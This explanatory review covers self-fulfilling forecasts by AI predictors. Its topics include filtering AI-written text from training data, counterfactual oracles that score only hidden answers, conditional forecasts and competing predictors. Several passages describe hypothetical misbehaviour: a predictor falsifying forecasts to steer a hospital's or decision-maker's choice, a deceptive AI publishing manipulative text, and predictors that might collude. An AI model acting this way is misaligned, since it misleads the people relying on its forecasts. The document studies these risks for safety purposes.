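A real predictor can follow a chain of predictions about predictions for only a few steps. Whether that is enough depends on how the world responds to the forecast. In the earlier coin example, the only fixed point was 75%. Starting at 50% and using each resulting chance as the next forecast gives 70%, 74% and 74.8%, so three steps come within 0.2 percentage points of it. For the lamp, as for the jammed road, the forecast alternates between 0% and 100%, so taking more steps doesn't help.

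The oracle's solution to the lamp problem also doesn't carry over directly to published forecasts, because readers can see the exact number, but differences between readers can have a similar effect. Suppose each driver in the road example avoids the road once the forecast reaches a different level, and the chance of a jam falls evenly from 100% to 0% as the forecast rises from 45% to 55%. A forecast of 50% is then accurate, but it is hard to find by trial and error because an error of one percentage point in the forecast changes the real chance of a jam by ten.

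A neural network doesn't have to follow such a chain explicitly. Meulemans and colleagues point out that a transformer trained on records of agents predicting each other always returns an answer, because it doesn't simulate the agents one inside another. They suggest that written reasoning about what others will predict could help an imperfect model. A perfect Bayesian predictor would gain nothing from this reasoning, because it adds computation but no new information.

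They also expect practical systems to violate the grain of truth condition, and leave open how much of the theory's benefit would survive. The bound on log loss gives a partial answer. If a rough hypothesis about the world loses only 0.01 nats more per observation than the truth, then over 1,000 observations a Bayesian predictor that includes it loses at most 10 nats more than the truth, plus a fixed amount set by the hypothesis's prior weight. A predictor therefore doesn't need a complete description of itself to predict well, but a good rough hypothesis has to exist. When the lamp reads the exact forecast, no predictor can average a loss below 0.69 nats a minute, which is what it would lose by always forecasting 50%. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, so the guarantee applies to them only to the extent that they approximate exact Bayesian updating.

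## Can AI-written text be kept out of what a model learns to predict?

Developers can keep out nearly all AI-written text by training only on text from before 2022, but the model then knows nothing about later events. To use recent text too, they have to find and remove the AI-written pages. If they filtered English web pages with current detectors, probably between 1% and 12% of what remained would still be AI-written.

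*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al.) considers removing AI-written text from training data as a safety measure. The goal is a model that learns from its training text that AIs exist but never expects an AI to have written the text it is predicting. Suppose someone prompts a model with the title of a paper that fully solves AI alignment. To use invented numbers, the model might put the chance that people write such a paper this year at 1 in 10,000, and the chance that a deceptive AI already exists and would publish one to manipulate its readers at 1 in 1,000. The AI is then ten times as likely to be the author, so the model writes what it expects that AI to write. A model that had learned that the text it predicts never comes from an AI should attribute the paper to people, however unlikely they are to write one.

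Hubinger and colleagues raise three objections to their own proposal. First, any AI text that gets past the filter contradicts the rule the model is supposed to learn. Second, even with a perfect filter, nobody knows how to control what a model infers about how its training data was collected. The third objection, which they think may be the most serious, is that an AI could persuade people to write text that serves its goals.

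### Detecting AI text in a training corpus

Detectors of AI-written text do very well on small, clean tests. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human texts and 200 texts by recent models, and neither made a mistake. This result doesn't rule out a small error rate, because a detector that misses 1.5% of AI texts would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 200.

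Web pages are harder to filter. Visokay and colleagues set their main detector, the free Open Pangram, to flag 1% of human-written benchmark texts, but it flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022 and far more of the bilingual ones. The false alarms clustered on particular websites, apparently because the detector reacts to page templates, so a filter could delete much of a human-written site. Trying to catch partly AI-written text also causes false alarms. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays from before ChatGPT and found very few false alarms when only the label "AI" counted as AI use, but many more when "mixed" counted too. Human readers may be no better. In Grigorian and Yaghoobian's *TimeCapsule* (2026), two humanities scholars mistook about 40% of genuine Victorian excerpts for machine-written text.

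The commercial detector Pangram 4 wrongly flagged almost no web pages from before 2022. On the benchmark where Open Pangram missed 28% of AI texts, Visokay and colleagues' results imply that Pangram 4 missed about 13%. Removing every page that either Open Pangram or Binoculars, another free detector, flagged would also leave in about 13% of the AI texts, but would delete more human text.

Suppose a developer filters 1,000 English-only pages, of which language models wrote or edited 328, the share that Visokay and colleagues estimate for August 2026:

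| | Open Pangram | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|
| AI pages left | 92 | 43 |
| Human pages lost | 30 | 0 |
| AI share of the remaining pages | 12.5% | 6.0% |

A detector would have to catch 98% of the AI pages to get their share down to 1%. Pangram may do this on text by recent models, if its perfect score carries over to ordinary web pages. The 13% comes from a benchmark that consists largely of text by models from around 2023. Detection would be worse in other languages, where Open Pangram caught 36% of AI texts and Pangram 4 caught 71%.

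The free detector is fast enough to filter a web crawl if many copies run at once. It processed about 30 texts a second, so one copy would need about 20 months to process the 1.6 billion usable pages in an average Common Crawl snapshot, but 600 copies could finish in about a day. Pangram 4 charges by the word, so Visokay and colleagues used it only to check their other detectors. Some developers already filter images this way. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that cut a collection from 5 billion images to 3 billion by removing duplicates and AI-generated images.

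### What a model might learn from filtered text

An imperfect filter mostly delays the inference that an AI wrote the text. In the earlier hidden-author example, each token of AI text added 0.05 nats of evidence. Filtering with Open Pangram lowers the starting log-odds of AI authorship by ln(0.955/0.28), or 1.2 nats, so the predictor needs about 25 more tokens to reach the same conclusion. With Pangram 4, the delay is about 41 tokens. The real delays would be longer, because the AI text that gets through the filter looks the most human.

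Even if the filter were perfect, several rules would fit the training data equally well. The model might learn "people wrote everything here", as its developers hope, or "everything here passed a detector". A model that learned the second rule could continue an AI's essay in the voice of an AI that evades detection. Hubinger and colleagues, discussing a related use of filtering, warn that a model might start predicting the filtering process. Which rule the model learned would matter as soon as it generated text, because its own output would enter its context and might be unlike anything in its training data. One could test for this by giving the model a chatbot's essay followed by "This article was written by", and comparing the probabilities it assigns to human and AI authors with those from a model trained on unfiltered data.

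The objection about people passing on AI text applies even without a superintelligence, because many people already write with chatbots. Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on 258 texts that people had written together with language models, which typically supplied about three quarters of the words. Open Pangram flagged 94% of these texts and Binoculars 34%. But if someone reads a chatbot's argument and retells it in their own words, a detector has nothing to find because the style is human. This is a serious problem if the aim is to keep out the ideas of a manipulative AI, though not if the aim is only to stop a model from expecting machine-like prose.

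### Training only on older text

A cut-off date for training data avoids the need to detect AI-written text. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training only on older data, from when a powerful AI was less likely to exist. The cut-off needn't be very early, because the web held very little text by language models before 2022.

Finance researchers have built suitable models for a different reason. A model that has read about a market crash can't be fairly tested on predicting it, so they train a separate version for each year. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) released ChatGPT-style versions of ChronoGPT, with cut-offs from 1999 onwards. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) and *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) each present a family of models with yearly cut-offs from 2013 to 2024.

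Other groups have gone back much further. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model trained on English text from before 1931, and Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built TypewriterLM. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) adds models trained on Polish from before 1918, and also lists Ranke-4B, a family with 4 billion parameters, 80 billion training tokens and cut-offs from 1913 to 1946. The table gives scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a description, where guessing gets 25%:

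| Model | Parameters | Size of corpus | Cut-off | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | 1.2 billion | – | 1875 | 25.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 | 49.8% |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | 100 billion tokens | 2024 | 53.2% |
| PIT-4B (Kelly and colleagues) | 4 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 2024 | 72.2% |

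Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of the same size as PIT-4B, scored 76.0%. The gap was wider over seven tests, where PIT-4B averaged 58.1% and Gemma 69.2%. A lack of recent text can't explain much of the gap, because the version of PIT-4B in the table was trained on text up to 2024. Yan and colleagues also found little difference between cut-offs, as their post-trained models averaged 39.4% with a 2013 cut-off and 41.8% with a 2024 one.

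The historical models do worse. Levine and colleagues compared Talkie with a "modern twin" trained on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. The twin did better overall, but leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two were similar on basic language and number tasks. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from errors in transcribing scanned texts. In a controlled experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. The tests are also written in modern prose, which gives modern models an advantage. When Luo and colleagues rewrote HellaSwag questions in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%.

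There is also much less old text than recent web text. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) reports 242 billion tokens in nearly a million public-domain books from Harvard Library. FineWeb, the web corpus behind PIT-4B, has 15 trillion tokens from 96 crawls. If each crawl contributed equally, the 30 from 2019 to 2021 would supply nearly 5 trillion. A developer who only wants to avoid AI text therefore has no reason to go back to 1913.

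### Leaks past the cut-off

Later text gets into these models too. Talkie has learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Luo and colleagues asked several historical models about events after their cut-offs, and counted an answer as a leak if it contained correct information that wasn't in the question. Talkie's rate was 0.9% and TypewriterLM's at most 0.6%. These rates may be too low, because the models often fail to reproduce facts from their training text. Under the same scoring, Talkie gave correct information about only 53% of the events before its cut-off, and TypewriterLM about 20%. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other series that the library had dated by their first volume.

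However, a correct answer about the future doesn't always come from leaked data. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (*Reading or Remembering?*, 2026) asked models whether US economic growth in a given quarter was above 2%. A ChronoGPT model with a 2011 cut-off scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, where 0.5 is chance, although it can't have known the answers. Common statistical tests for whether a model has seen a document didn't help, since they mostly sorted documents by period and type. Searching the corpus directly worked better, and showed that the central-bank documents in OLMo-2's training data end in November 2022, a year before the model's official cut-off.

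Web crawls make the check easier, because a page that a crawler saved in 2021 can't contain text from 2023. Yan and colleagues filter by crawl date for this reason, even though many pages are much older than their crawl date.

Post-training can then bring AI text back in. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge Talkie's answers and trained Talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After reinforcement learning, an earlier version wrote in listicles. Yan and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro turn old web pages into questions and answers, using only words from the page and a short list of function words. This keeps out later facts, but an AI still arranged the words. Luo and colleagues went further and took TypewriterLM's example answers from historical documents, so language models wrote only the questions. A developer who wanted no AI text at all would need people to write the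 questions too.

### Labelling instead of removing

Developers could also keep all the text and label where it came from. Hubinger and colleagues describe a version in which special markers at random points in a document enclose its web address and date. A user could then ask for a page from a particular site and year, or end a prompt with an opening marker to have the model guess the text's source. There is some evidence that such labels work. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, Dhingra and colleagues found in 2022 that date labels improved models' recall of facts that change over time.

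A label that says "human" or "AI" would be less useful if it came from a detector. With Open Pangram, 12.5% of the English pages labelled "human" would still be AI-written, the same share as in the filtered corpus. The detector also uses only the text, so its verdict adds nothing that a perfect reader couldn't get from the same text. Dates and web addresses do add information. Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 pages from before 2022, and even if both were AI-written, the share in those years would be 0.01%. Starting from that share, at 0.05 nats of evidence per token, it would take about 184 tokens to make an AI author as likely as a human one, compared with about 14 on a current English page. Web addresses help less. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 6% of pages on .edu and .gov sites contain AI text, compared with 29.5% on .com sites.

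Without a date label, a model seems to treat text as written around the time its training data ends. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimated the year that each of 13 models treats as the present, and found that it differed from the model's cut-off by 0.85 years on average. In OLMo 2, that year changed when a later training stage used a different mix of data. A model trained on text up to 2021 should therefore treat text as human-written by default, but further training on recent text could change this.

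Labels only work if the model treats them as reliable, so Hubinger and colleagues want developers to give the model clear evidence that every label in training is genuine. False labels at the time of use, such as a future date, may then be harmless, provided the model has learned to predict its training data rather than any text that resembles it. However, a model trained with labels has still learned to write like an AI, and a label may not fully suppress what it has learned. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Li and colleagues of a 52% gap between models told to ignore their knowledge and models that never had it.

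### What developers would give up

Filtering with Open Pangram would delete about 27% of current English pages, most of them AI-written. The model could still learn from what people write about AI, but it would lose many examples of AI output. Papers and news stories often quote chatbots at length, and a strict filter would remove those passages too.

A 2021 cut-off has much greater drawbacks, and they grow every year. Hubinger and colleagues suggest building datasets now that are large and rich enough to stay useful for a long time, but such datasets can't contain later discoveries. Users could paste recent documents into the prompt, though this would let AI text back in. Knowledge about AI also becomes outdated quickly. Yan and colleagues asked their 2024 model about Claude Code, which was released in February 2025, and it made up an answer. A model with a 2021 cut-off would know modern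 chatbots only through forecasts, science fiction and their weaker predecessors.

Talkie avoids AI-written text, but it doesn't meet the original aim of a model that knows AIs exist, because its sources predate digital computers. The filtered model that Tice and colleagues trained without most text *about* AI has a similar gap, despite its modern data. A developer who wants accurate knowledge of AI with little AI-written text could combine a large pre-2022 corpus with a smaller set of recent texts with documented human authors, and label both with their dates. Interviews, court transcripts and commissioned reports are natural candidates for the recent set, though some contributors to these also use chatbots.

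## Can questions and scoring rules remove a prediction's own influence?

Scoring rules can remove a predictor's reason to manipulate events, but they can't stop people from reacting to the forecasts they read. One design, the counterfactual oracle, rewards honest answers about what would happen if nobody saw them. In another, the predictor gives a separate forecast for each decision people could make. These forecasts are more useful, but a single predictor can raise its score by steering the decision. One remedy is to make two or more predictors compete.

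### Scoring only the hidden answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed the counterfactual oracle in 2017. It works in four steps:

1. Someone asks a question that a machine can check later, such as what a company's profit will be.
2. The oracle answers, and a random draw decides whether to hide the answer.
3. Usually the draw doesn't hide it. The oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.
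4. Occasionally the draw does hide it, and nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, and in those cases the answer can't affect the outcome. Honest reporting is therefore its best strategy, as in the usual theory of scoring. Even an oracle that would manipulate its readers for a reward has no reason to, because it earns nothing when its answer is read. The argument assumes that the oracle can't tamper with the automatic system.

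In the bank-run example, suppose the chance of a run would be 20% if nobody saw a forecast. Under ordinary quadratic scoring, the oracle did best by announcing that a run was certain. Under the new rule, announcing certainty has an expected score of −0.6 when the forecast is hidden from readers, compared with 0.68 for an answer of 20%, so the oracle reports 20%. This is an honest estimate of the chance of a run if nobody sees the forecast, but when the newspaper publishes it, the chance falls to 15.8%, which is the figure readers care about.

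Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment with 26 fictional companies shows the same gap. They trained a small neural network only on hidden forecasts of the companies' profits, and its error on those forecasts fell to zero. Its published forecasts were still wrong because publication raised each profit to 1.3 times the forecast. If people ask about every company equally often, the published forecasts end up with a root-mean-square error of about 4.4, compared with an average profit of 12.5 without a forecast.

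*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two parallel worlds, the actual one and one where nobody reads the answer. The reward depends only on the second, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the world model the system uses for planning. No real answers have to be withheld, but the model must then accurately represent a world where nobody reads the answer, with no real cases to test it against.

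### When is the unread world the right one?

For warnings, the right world to predict is often the one in which no one reads the prediction. People who ask an oracle about future risks want to know what will go wrong if they do nothing, so that they can prevent it. The 90% forecast in the earlier hospital example worked as a warning of this kind.

Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that people who ask a question know they will read the answer. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world. Heitzig would let the answer influence the outcome but remove the oracle's choice between self-fulfilling answers by having it report a range of probabilities chosen by a fixed rule.

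The rule selects the smallest range that remains correct however readers narrow it down. Under certain conditions, this range runs from the chance without a forecast to the fixed point that repeated correction would reach. For the bank, the chance without a forecast is 20%, and repeated correction gives 15.8%, 12.9%, 11.3% and eventually 10%, so the oracle reports "10% to 20%". This requires that readers' reaction to a range always falls within the span of their reactions to the individual numbers in it.

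The oracle has nothing left to choose, but the range depends heavily on the starting point. If the chance without a forecast were 65%, the range would be 65% to 90%. A variant that covers every fixed point would give 10% to 90%, which is hardly useful to a depositor. The oracle also has to estimate how people would react to ranges that nobody has published, and Heitzig leaves open how it could learn this.

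Another option, suggested by Armstrong and O'Rourke, is to ask questions where publishing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. If the newspaper asked only whether a run was more likely than not, "no" would be correct at both 20% and 15.8%. Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of safe answers. Its users read the answers it is scored on, so it could still favour a self-fulfilling one, but it has much less room to manipulate them.

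### Can the answers stay hidden?

People who don't get an answer to an important question will probably ask again. If they ask a second oracle, the first may predict this. In the bank example, it would predict that the second oracle will publish 20% and would therefore report 15.8%. With more oracles in the chain, the answer approaches the fixed point of 10%. If the chance without a forecast had been 65%, the same chain would have approached 90%, even though each oracle reported its actual estimate.

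Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid people from asking another oracle when the first one's answer is hidden. Rubi and Johannes point out that people could still rephrase the question, and that separate companies may each have an oracle. Each oracle would then predict a world in which people read the other's forecast. A single draw that hid every oracle's answer would solve this, but rival companies would have to agree to share it. If each oracle had its own independent draw that hid 1% of answers, both answers would be hidden only once in 10,000 questions.

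Hiding answers very rarely could also distort the model's forecasts. In theory, a random draw contains no information about the bank, but a trained model might learn to predict what happens when nobody reads its answer, whatever the reason. Suppose the draw hides one answer in a million, and a disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing anyone from reading an answer. Disasters would then cause about 99% of unread answers, and the model's forecasts would be far too pessimistic. Hiding 5% of answers would reduce that share to about 0.2%. Training on answers that the draw actually hid should also correct the error, since nearly all of them would come from ordinary times.

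Long-range questions are harder to fix because nobody can score a forecast about 2050 until 2050. If the draw hides 1% of answers, people also have to ask about 100 questions to get one training example. Rubi and Johannes suggest it may be possible to chain short forecasts into a longer one, but errors would accumulate. If each monthly step had an independent 99% chance of being right, a ten-year chain would have only about a 30% chance of being right at every step.

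Some questions also need an experiment. For example, an oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if someone tests the treatment after the draw has hidden its answer. People would therefore have to run some tests without the oracle's advice on whether those tests were worthwhile.

### Worlds without predictors

One could ask the predictor to assume that its answer has no influence, instead of hiding the answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests a question such as "how likely is this event if your answer is deleted immediately?" This works only if the scenario is consistent with what the model has learned. A conditional probability divides by the probability of the condition, so it is undefined if the model assigns the condition zero probability, and any answer would then be equally valid. The paper also proposes that a second copy of the system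 check whether showing the answer to people could cause harm.

Rubi and Johannes argue that asking about a world in which the predictor doesn't exist could again lead to a fixed point, through a chain of imagined oracles. The question is evidence that people want an oracle's answer, so if they had no oracle, they would probably build one and ask it the same question. That oracle would then reason in the same way.

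Excluding all possible oracles would break the chain, but it would also make the imagined world very different from ours. Such a world might still produce useful safety research, but little guidance on how to regulate AI. It is also unclear what counts as an oracle, since trading software and human commentators make self-fulfilling forecasts too. Finally, there are no outcomes from such a world to train on.

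One commenter suggested imagining a world in which oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions, as if by a law of nature. People there would have no reason to build another oracle. Rubi and Johannes also consider replacing the oracle with a simple system that gives fixed probabilities. The oracle's answer then depends on which probabilities the replacement gives. If the replacement always forecast a 50% chance of a bank run, the oracle would report 47.6%, far from the 20% chance without any forecast.

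### Asking about the past

A forecast published today can't change whether a bank failed in 1931. Questions about the past therefore have no self-fulfilling answers, as long as whoever determines the correct answer doesn't rely on the forecast. Such questions could help with lost records or unexplained accidents, but most decisions depend on the future.

To get new ideas from the past, someone might ask a model what researchers would have written in an alternative history, but the model's own existence can distort the answer. Suppose a prompt describes a version of 2015 in which nobody has publicly worked on AI for decades, and one in 1,000 such worlds contains a secret AI project. If the model treats the prompt as a description of its own world, it rules out the other 999 because they contain no AI. It then assigns probability 1 to a secret project, and may continue the text as that project's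 AI would.

The error comes from treating a fact about the person asking as a fact about the world being asked about. Training on historical documents may discourage it, because a model's existence doesn't help it predict a newspaper from 1931. But predicting those documents never requires the model to make predictions about a world where it could not have been built, so training doesn't determine how it will handle one. Restricting the training data to older text would remove many clues about modern AI, though a model could still infer from being asked a question that someone had built it.

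### Consequence-blindness

An oracle is consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of its prediction when choosing it. Rubi and Johannes explain that asking about a world where nobody reads the prediction doesn't guarantee this, because the oracle could describe that world while still choosing its words for their effect on real readers. Similarly, people discussing whether Harry Potter could beat Superman know the fight is fictional, but they may still choose an answer that impresses their friends.

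Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out by assuming that the oracle maximises only its reward for the current question. If it instead maximised its total score over many questions, scoring only hidden answers would not remove the incentive to distort answers. Suppose the draw hides 1% of answers. A distorted answer might lose 0.5 points if hidden, an expected loss of 0.005 points. If readers responded by asking easier questions, and this added 0.1 points to each hidden answer among the next 1,000, the expected gain would be about 1 point.

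Historical training data, which the oracle's forecasts never affected, doesn't determine which kind of oracle develops. On this data, an oracle that scores each forecast separately does exactly as well as one that aims for a future that is easy to predict. The data also doesn't determine whether the oracle should predict the real world, a world in which nobody reads its forecast, or a world in which it mistakes its own forecast for another system's. Rubi and Johannes think an oracle may well focus only on the current question by default, but they know of no way to guarantee this.

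Even that would not be enough if the oracle treated its answer as evidence about what its copies would say. Suppose a hidden oracle knows that an identical copy is publishing a forecast for the same bank. It might expect the copy's answer to match its own. Its expected score would then be the same as if people read its own answer, so it would again do best by predicting that a run was certain. An oracle that considered only the effects of its answer would treat the copy's forecast as fixed.

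*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that can forecast what would happen if people read a particular answer, but training never rewards it for what its answers bring about. It trains on a fixed dataset, and developers use only that dataset to choose between versions. If several forecasts would each make themselves true, a separate program chooses among them by written rules that people can inspect. That program can also withhold an answer that would raise the probability of serious harm too much.

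Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training favours some over others, and C is a limit on how much training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most 0.1%. They argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training doesn't reward those errors. These arguments are plausible, but the theorem is no reason to trust a particular network until someone can estimate both numbers.

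### A forecast for each decision

If a forecast affects an outcome only through someone's decision, the predictor can give a separate forecast for each possible decision. Climate scientists do this when they project temperatures under different emissions scenarios. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives a simplified example about Covid-19. Officials impose social distancing only if the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%. There are always few cases with distancing and many without it, so no single forecast can be right. But a forecast of few cases with distancing and many without it is correct whatever the officials do.

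The forecast may affect the outcome only through the decision, and nothing else may influence both the decision and the outcome. The paper proves that if we know only which variables affect which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only under these conditions. Conditioning a bank-run forecast on whether the central bank guarantees deposits wouldn't be enough, because depositors also read the forecast. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast for each restaurant but not for each dish, so the predictor could still influence what the diner orders.

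Even when conditional forecasts work, a predictor can use them to steer the decision. Hudson repeats an example by Othman and Sandholm (2010) in which one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%. If the predictor reports both honestly, the decision-maker takes the better action, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If it claims that the better action succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision-maker takes the other one, so the expected error falls to about 0.19 and the false forecast is never tested.

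In the hospital example, 90% of patients die without extra care and 20% die with it. A predictor could claim that 95% would die with extra care, so the hospital would withhold it. Its forecast that 90% would die without extra care would then be accurate, with an expected squared error of 0.09. An honest predictor would lead the hospital to provide the care and would have an expected squared error of 0.16, because survival with care is harder to predict.

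Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this for a single predictor if the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast. One solution is to choose actions at random and divide each score by the probability of the action taken. A forecast for an action with a 1% chance then counts 100 times as much when someone takes that action, so the predictor can't gain by making the action less likely. But choosing at random would sometimes require the hospital to refuse care that it believed would save a patient.

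Another solution is to reward the predictor mainly for good outcomes. If success is worth 1 point and the two actions' success rates differ by more than 20 percentage points, the decision-maker can include an accuracy bonus of up to 0.2 points. The predictor would then lose more by steering towards the worse action than it could gain from the bonus. This requires the decision-maker to put a value on every outcome, which is often the hardest part.

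*Conditional Forecasts* also proposes removing the reward for predictability. The expected squared error of a forecast f for an event with probability p is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term measures how unpredictable the event is, so the score should include only the first. For the bank, a forecast of 100% would get a penalty of about 0.003, while each of the three honest forecasts would get zero. In practice, someone has to estimate p from several similar cases in which people saw the same forecast. The score also gives no reason to prefer the honest 10% forecast to the honest 90% forecast.

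### Making predictors compete

Hudson's joint scoring rule gives each predictor its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. With two predictors, their scores under this rule always sum to zero. If both make the same forecasts, both get zero, however predictable the outcome is. Neither gains by steering the decision towards a predictable outcome, because that would raise both accuracy scores equally.

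The decision-maker also needs a rule for when predictors disagree. In Hudson's main theorem, the decision-maker uses the most favourable forecast for each action and then takes the action that looks best. Suppose one predictor tells the hospital that 95% of patients would die with extra care, and the other honestly says 20%. The hospital provides the care, and the honest predictor gains (0.95 − 0.20)² ≈ 0.56 points on average, which the other loses. If a predictor instead claims that only 10% would die without extra care, the hospital withholds it, and an honest rival gains 0.64 points on average.

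The theorem covers two or more predictors whose accuracy score is strictly proper and treats all outcomes alike. In every Nash equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities, and every predictor reports honestly about that action. Honest reporting about all actions is also always an equilibrium. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can provide these incentives, so the incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

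The guarantee is weaker for actions that nobody takes. Both predictors could predict that 50% of patients would die without extra care, when the true figure is 90%, and neither would be penalized. To get honest forecasts for more actions, the decision-maker can choose at random between several acceptable ones, without trying a terrible one. Even a long list is manageable, because repeatedly comparing one half of the remaining actions with the other finds the best of 1,024 in ten rounds.

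The theorem assumes that all predictors know the true probabilities. If one doesn't, honesty may not be its best strategy. Suppose a drug works for either 80% or 20% of patients, with equal probability, and only one of two predictors knows which. Both know that surgery works for 45%. The uninformed predictor's honest forecast for the drug is 50%, which leads the hospital to use the drug even when it works for only 20%. The predictor then loses an average of 0.09 points. If it instead forecast just under 45%, it would lose only 0.06, because the hospital would choose surgery whenever the informed predictor reported 20%. In this example, the false forecast also improves the hospital's decision.

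Hudson tested the rule in the same simulation in which a single model had learned to steer a decision-maker choosing among eight actions. In one version, the model competed against an identical copy of itself. In another, it made two slightly different forecasts by randomly switching off parts of the network, and these competed with each other. In both, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

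Competition also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as cutting the learning signal that passed through the decision, as expected, because the two methods produce nearly the same updates. The version with two different forecasts reduced manipulation faster and further. Hudson first suggested that this version led the decision-maker to try a wider range of actions, and later that small disagreements created an incentive to get the more accurate forecast's action chosen. The results held when the decision-maker averaged the forecasts and when Hudson used a different accuracy score. But the experiments used small networks in an artificial world, and they don't show whether two capable models would collude.

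A public forecast has no single decision-maker among its readers, but the newspaper decides what to print. It could ask competing predictors for the chance of a bank run after each forecast it might publish. Honest predictors would say that printing 10% leads to a 10% chance and printing 90% leads to a 90% chance. Printing 1% would lower the chance to 8.1%, but that forecast would be false. The newspaper could require accuracy and then choose 10%, so its editors, not the predictors, would choose between the self-fulfilling forecasts.
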